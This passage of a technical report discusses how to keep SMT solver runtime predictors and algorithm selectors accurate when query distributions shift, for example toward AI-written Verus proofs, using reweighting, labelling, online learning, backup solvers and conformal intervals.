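The held-back queries should come from projects that the classifier has not seen, because otherwise it may only learn to recognise projects. The test also needs a control in which the classifier separates two groups of human-written projects. A classifier could probably separate DICE* from vWasm by file size alone, though people wrote both. If it separates the two human-written groups as easily as it separates human-written from AI-written projects, its accuracy is weak evidence that it detects authorship.

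The classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the predictor will fail. It may be high because the classifier relies on differences that don't affect solver time, such as longer variable names, or low because the features leave out whatever has changed, such as the type in the two-solver example.

Tracking the prediction error catches this second case. A user who always runs solver A expects two or three timeouts in 50 queries from the old mix but will see about 20 from the new one. However, the warning comes only after the predictions have gone wrong.

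A selector's log also contains only the times of the solvers it chose. It would show A timing out, but not that B would have finished in 20 seconds. To find that out, the team must run every solver on a small random sample of new queries. *ST-GNN-AAAS* (2026), which describes a selector for the travelling-salesman problem, does a similar check by comparing each solver's average rank on the training and test data, and reports a possible shift. In the two-solver example, A's average rank would go from 1.05 to 1.40.

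### Reweighting old data

If the new queries resemble some of the old ones, a team can make those old queries count for more in training. The weight of a query is its frequency in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one:

```
type 1:   0.60 / 0.95  ≈  0.63
type 2:   0.40 / 0.05  =  8
```

With these weights, the old data give the correct averages for the new mix, 49.2 seconds for A and 14.0 seconds for B. A team that wants one solver for everything would then switch to B without timing any new queries.

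In practice, nobody knows the two frequencies for a long list of features, but the shift classifier can estimate their ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of old and new queries, it should give a type 2 query an 89% chance of being new (0.40 / 0.45). This is equivalent to odds of 8 to 1, so the query's weight is 8.

Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, because a few queries now carry much of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted queries that would give estimates as precise. For 1,000 old queries, 950 of them type 1,

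```
n_eff  =  (Σ w)² / Σ w²
       =  1,000² / (950 · 0.63² + 50 · 8²)
       ≈  279
```

The 50 type 2 queries now carry 40% of the total weight. If they all came from one project, the predictor would depend heavily on that project's patterns, and the formula does not account for this.

Reweighting cannot handle a type of query that is absent from the old data. Its old frequency is zero, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no running times to weight. Reweighting also doesn't help when the features omit what has changed, such as the query type or the choice of trigger, because every query then gets a weight of 1.

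Adding altered copies of old problems has similar limits. Tanaka and colleagues tried this in numerical optimisation, using copies that changed a problem's scores but kept their order. They trained on 23 of 24 test functions, predicted an algorithm's performance on the remaining one, and repeated this for every function. R² was negative in all 36 conditions, with or without the copies. Shuffled and renamed copies of SMT queries could train a predictor to ignore names and order, but they would not expose it to a new style of proof.

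Synthetic formulas may sometimes work better than altered copies. Scott and colleagues mention earlier work in which a selector for floating-point formulas generalised from randomly generated formulas to industrial ones.

### Labelling new queries

A labelled query is one that the team has run on the solvers, with their times recorded. This is the surest way to learn about new kinds of query, but it can be expensive. In the worst case, when every run times out, labelling 10,000 queries on five solvers with a 60-second limit takes

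```
10,000 · 5 · 60 s  =  3,000,000 s  ≈  833 processor-hours
```

If every run timed out, running each query once would take about 833 hours, and running 60 reordered variants of each query to measure instability would raise this to 50,000 hours. The usual time is much lower. If 90% of the runs finish in an average of one second, running each query once takes 96 hours, 83 of which are spent on timeouts.

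A team that uses only Z3 already has most of its labels, because its log records Z3's time on every query. It needs new runs only for variants and for timeouts that it reruns with a longer limit. The 833 hours are therefore needed mainly for choosing among solvers. Bach and Iser (2022) found that the benefit of adding more Boolean solvers to a portfolio falls very quickly, and that their prediction models gained nothing beyond very small portfolios. If the same is true of SMT solvers, labelling queries with two solvers instead of five would reduce the worst case to 333 hours.

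Active learning reduces the computation needed to gather training data by choosing which solver runs to make. It trains a model on a few labelled queries, uses the model to help choose the next batch, and repeats. Volpato and Song (2019) reported equal or better selection of Boolean solvers with less training data in *Active learning to optimise time-expensive algorithm selection*.

Kuş, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Frugal Algorithm Selection*, tested three ways to save time on six collections of Boolean, constraint and related problems, none of them SMT:

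- label the problems on which the current model is least certain, instead of random ones
- train an extra model to predict which solvers will time out, and leave those out of the vote
- start with a short time limit and raise it only when accuracy stops improving

In most cases, these methods matched a selector trained on all the data while using less than 60% of the labelling time, and in some cases 10%. The rising time limit helped most. Choosing problems the model was uncertain about was no better than choosing at random, probably because it ignores how long each run takes, and those problems may be slow.

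A short time limit reduces the time needed to find out which solver is faster. Suppose one solver takes 2 seconds on a query and the other doesn't finish within 60. Running both takes 62 seconds with a 60-second limit but only 7 with a 5-second limit, and either way the first solver is faster. That result is enough to train a selector, but for training a runtime predictor, the shorter run shows only that the second solver takes more than 5 seconds.

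Some evidence suggests that short time limits also work for SMT. Scott and colleagues ran 23 settings of cvc5 for 60 seconds each on formulas with "for all" statements, and used the results to choose settings for runs of up to 20 minutes. Their selector solved 48,850 of 65,932 formulas, while cvc5's hand-tuned competition schedule solved 48,068.

### Training on the target domain

Scott and colleagues advise users whose queries differ from the competition's to add their own running times and rebuild MachSMT. They also tested MachSMT on a single domain, using queries from SecGuru, a Microsoft tool that checks firewall and router rules by turning them into bit-vector queries. They trained MachSMT on 5,000 of these queries and tested it on 5,000 others, with Bitwuzla, cvc5 and Z3 as the solvers.

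With its standard features, MachSMT's PAR-2 score was 42.5% better than that of Bitwuzla, the best single solver. Adding a few facts about each query's origin raised the improvement to 77.3%. These facts were whether the query came from a firewall or a router, how many rules of each kind it encoded, and how wide its address and port ranges were. The added features therefore cut MachSMT's score by about 60%, from 57.5% of Bitwuzla's to 22.7%.

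The experiment did not include a version of MachSMT trained on general SMT-LIB formulas, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on the right domain. Training and test queries also came from the same tool. The experiment does suggest that people who know where the queries come from can supply features that a general predictor lacks. For Verus, these could be the number of assertions in a proof, the attempt number, or the number of terms that match each trigger, but nobody appears to have tested them.

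Teams can also adapt the solver to their queries. In *Targeted Configuration of an SMT Solver*, Hůla, Jakubův and colleagues generated more than 5,000 settings for Bitwuzla and kept 140 that complemented one another. They ran each setting on 2,000 bit-vector formulas for up to 60 seconds per formula, or up to 4,667 processor-hours in total, and used the results to train a selector to choose among the settings. On 1,000 other formulas from the same pool, with a one-second limit, the selector solved 689 and Bitwuzla's competition setting solved 460. With a 60-second limit, the selector solved only 18 more, 956 compared with 938.

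In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), language-model agents tune the solver using its documentation, source code and past experiments. The paper warns that a setting that works on one workload may fail on another. New settings also change running times, so a team that retunes its solver has to label its queries again.

### Learning during use

A team can avoid a separate training stage by updating the selector after every query. MedleySolver (Pimpalkhare, Mora and colleagues, 2021) does this for SMT. It orders the solvers for each query, gives each one a time limit, and moves on to the next if the time runs out.

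One version uses 24 quickly computed features to find the ten most similar past queries, then ranks the solvers by how many of those ten they solved. Another version ignores features and counts each solver's successes and failures. It draws a random score for each solver from the range of success rates that fit its record, then sorts the solvers by score. A solver with a good record usually comes first, but one with few runs sometimes does, so the system keeps learning about it.

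The time limits rest on an observation that solvers usually succeed early or not at all. MedleySolver models a solver's running times as an exponential distribution with rate λ, the inverse of the mean. For an overall limit T, it stops the solver at the time t after which the chance of a late success is only δ:

```
t = − ln( δ + e^(−λT) ) / λ
```

With T = 60 seconds and δ = 5%, a solver that averages 5 seconds gets 15 seconds, and one that averages 20 seconds gets 46. MedleySolver can estimate λ from all past queries or only from similar ones.

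Pimpalkhare and colleagues tested MedleySolver with six solvers on 2,000 queries, 500 from each of four sources. The table gives total PAR-2 scores in seconds, first with MedleySolver restarted for each source, then with one continuous run on all four.

| Order based on | Time limits based on | Restarted | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success counts | All past queries | 25,159 | 51,757 |
| Success counts | Similar past queries | 27,432 | 27,556 |
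| Similar past queries | All past queries | 23,532 | 29,111 |
| Similar past queries | Similar past queries | 26,843 | 25,134 |
| Z3 alone | – | 42,007 | 42,007 |
| Virtual best solver | – | 12,787 | 12,787 |

The version without features did twice as badly when it reused what it had learned from one source on another, while the version that used similar queries for both decisions did slightly better. Mixing sources can therefore still make a system that learns during use perform worse, and features help identify which past queries are relevant. For AI-written code, this suggests either restarting the learning when the author model changes or including the author as a feature.

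The best continuous version solved 1,813 queries to Z3's 1,685, closing 58% of the gap between Z3 and the virtual best solver. But Z3 alone beat every version on the queries from Uclid5, a verification tool, solving 484 of 500. Dafny and Verus projects are probably more like the Uclid5 set, because Z3 dominates there too, and a system that keeps trying other solvers will waste time on them.

Training in advance still gave better choices. On 1,200 test queries, MachSMT scored 12,539 and MedleySolver 18,566, where lower is better. MachSMT saved about 5 seconds per query, but first needed about 300,000 seconds to collect training data and build its models. It would need roughly 60,000 queries to recover that time, and the solvers and the mix of queries would have to stay much the same throughout. Pimpalkhare and colleagues point out that a trained model is also tied to particular solver versions.

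*Lightweight Online Learning for Sets of Related Problems in Automated Reasoning* (2023) describes a system that learns from an even narrower source, the earlier problems in the same task. The system solves some early problems several times with different settings, trains a model on the results and uses it to choose settings for later ones. It stops experimenting when the estimated learning time passes a threshold. Wu, Hahn and colleagues tested it on hardware model checking with a Boolean solver. In slides on this work, Wu (2023) describes selectors trained in advance as "Not distribution-shift proof".

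An agent's attempts at one proof are also a set of related problems. If an obligation took 3 seconds on the fourth attempt and the agent then edits a different part of the function, 3 seconds is a natural forecast for the fifth. This forecast needs no model or training data, though solver instability would sometimes make it badly wrong. A trained predictor should have to beat this forecast before being used inside an agent's loop.

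A predictor that learns during use has incomplete data, because each query reveals times only for the solvers that ran. If a solver was stopped early, its time is known only as a lower bound. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2022) examines how well methods like MedleySolver's can handle such data, and notes that the problem has received little attention.

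### Backup solvers

A backup limits the damage from a wrong choice, whatever caused it. The simplest scheme switches back and forth between the chosen solver and a backup, giving each half the time. If they would take t₁ and t₂ seconds alone, the query takes at most about

```
2 · min(t₁, t₂)
```

With two processors, both solvers can run at full speed. The user then waits only as long as the faster solver takes, but the two together use twice that much processor time.

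In the two-solver example, sharing time equally makes type 1 queries take 4 seconds, twice A's time, and type 2 queries take 40 seconds, twice B's. The table compares this with three alternatives, none of which requires knowing a query's type.

| | Old mix (95/5) | New mix (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 7.9 | 49.2 |
| B alone | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| A and B share time equally | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| A for 5 seconds, then B | 3.2 | 11.2 |

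Equal sharing is faster than either solver alone on the old mix. On the new mix it is somewhat slower than B but far faster than A. Running A for 5 seconds first is faster than equal sharing, because A either succeeds within 2 seconds or not at all. If a change in the queries made A take 6 seconds on type 1, this schedule would stop A just before it finished, while equal sharing would solve the query in 12 seconds.

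Equal sharing can also make queries time out. With a 60-second limit, each solver gets 30 seconds, so a query that takes the faster solver 40 seconds is lost. An unequal split reduces this risk but leaves less time for the backup solver. If A gets 80% of the time, B would need 100 seconds of elapsed time to solve a type 2 query, so the query times out.

MachSMT can divide time among solvers, giving solver i a share proportional to e^(−xᵢ), where xᵢ is its predicted runtime. If the predictions are 2 and 10, measured in seconds, the second solver gets only 0.03% of the time, which would leave almost no time for a backup if the first prediction were wrong. In the cvc5 experiment, dividing the time this way solved 116 more formulas than giving it all to the first choice. The difference was much larger for MedleySolver, whose PAR-2 score was 350% worse when it ran only the first solver.

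*Data Driven Design and Evaluation of SMT Meta Solving Strategies* also considers taking a majority vote among solvers to guard against wrong answers, and making a second attempt that depends on the first answer. A second attempt could help when a proof ends in a quick "unknown", since most of the time limit remains.

For Dafny and Verus, the best backup may be Z3 itself with a different setting or statement order, because developers tune these verifiers to Z3. The earlier query needs 2 seconds in 80% of its orderings and 50 seconds in the rest, so one ordering takes 11.6 seconds on average. If two orderings are chosen independently, the chance that at least one is fast is 96%. If they share the time equally, with no time limit, the average time until the first one finishes is about 7.8 seconds.

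Another safeguard is to return to the default solver when the predictor looks unreliable. In all six of SMTgazer's transfer tests, this would have meant running Yices alone, which was faster. MachSMT has such a fallback, but decides whether to use it by testing on the training data, so it would not detect a change in the new queries. *Cubing for Tuning* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2026) describes a system that tests on the current problem instead. It splits a hard formula into pieces, tunes the solver on some of them and checks the new setting on others. If the new setting is no better than the default, the system tries it briefly on each remaining piece and then switches to the default. The paper tests this on Boolean formulas and neural networks.

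### Prediction intervals

A forecast of 3 seconds is more useful with a range. Conformal prediction can produce one from any predictor, without assuming a particular distribution of running times. The team sets aside some labelled queries, divides each actual time by the predicted time, and sorts the ratios from smallest to largest. With 99 queries, the 90th ratio gives a 90% upper limit. If that ratio is 4, a forecast of 3 seconds becomes "at most 12 seconds", and on average at least 90% of new queries will stay within their limits. Timeouts can be counted as the largest ratios, so their exact times don't matter if fewer than 10% of the queries time out.

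The guarantee requires the new queries to come from the same distribution as the 99. Suppose a predictor for solver A is not given the query type and always forecasts 2 seconds. That forecast is right for 95% of queries in the old mix, so the 90% limit will usually be 2 seconds. In the new mix, only 60% of queries stay within that limit. More generally, the share of queries within a fixed limit can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is 35 percentage points here.

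Weighting the 99 queries as in the earlier calculation would correct the limit if the features include the type. Replacing them with recent queries from the log would correct it even without the type. About 40 of the 99 would then be timeouts, so the 90% limit would correctly rise above 60 seconds. But if the recent queries all came from an agent's attempts at one function, they would provide little information about the next function.

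*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses the method to decide when to stop a solver that looks for the best solution to a planning or scheduling problem. A neural network estimates how far the current solution is from the best one, and the solver stops when the estimate falls below a calibrated threshold. The user still gets a nearly optimal solution, whereas an SMT solver that stops early gives no proof. Using a 90% limit as a cut-off for SMT queries could therefore lose up to a tenth of the proofs that would have succeeded. It is safer to start a backup solver at that point, or to tell the agent that the query is slower than expected.

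### A fair test

According to Lu and colleagues, selectors are usually tested on queries drawn from the same distribution as their training queries. A test for AI-written code cannot assume this. Splitting an agent's log at random would be especially misleading, because different attempts at the same function would appear in both the training and test sets.

The held-out Verus projects of Shah and colleagues are a useful model, although they served to test a solver and not a predictor. A test of a predictor could hold out several things in turn:

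| Held out from training | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Whole human-written projects | The effect of a new project |
| AI proofs of functions in those projects | The further effect of the author |
| All proofs by one author model | Whether retraining on some models helps with another |
| All proofs after a certain date | How long a predictor stays accurate |
| Failed drafts | Accuracy on the queries an agent sends while working |

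The first row is the control for the second. If the predictor does equally badly on new human-written and AI-written projects, the problem is the change of project, not the use of a language model to write the code. All of these tests should use the same verifier and solver versions, and a separate test should cover upgrades.

Matched proofs give the clearest measure of the author's effect. For each function, the tester takes a human proof and an AI proof of the same specification, runs Z3 on many reordered variants of each, and records the median times t_H and t_AI. With p_H and p_AI as the predicted times, the difference in error is

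```
d  =  | ln(p_AI / t_AI) |  −  | ln(p_H / t_H) |
```

Suppose the predictor estimates 2 seconds for a human proof that takes 2.5, and 2.2 seconds for an AI proof that takes 8.8. The predictions are off by factors of 1.25 and 4, so the error factor for the AI proof is 3.2 times as large, and d is about 1.16. An average d near zero would mean that the predictor is about equally accurate for human and AI proofs, even if AI proofs take longer.

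The 688 matched proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench would be enough to start. With 60 variants of each proof and a 60-second limit, the worst case is 1,376 processor-hours for each query a proof produces, though most queries would finish much sooner. Because the functions come from only eight systems, the uncertainty in the average should be calculated to reflect differences between systems, without assuming that the 688 functions are independent.

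Matched pairs leave out every function the model failed to prove, so failed drafts need a separate comparison. Few projects keep their human developers' failed drafts, so someone would have to record developers as they work, logging their work the same way as the agents'.

The test should report errors in predicted time separately from raw PAR-2 scores. It should also include the simple alternatives: always running the solver that did best on the training data, splitting the time with a backup solver, and using the previous attempt's time as the prediction.
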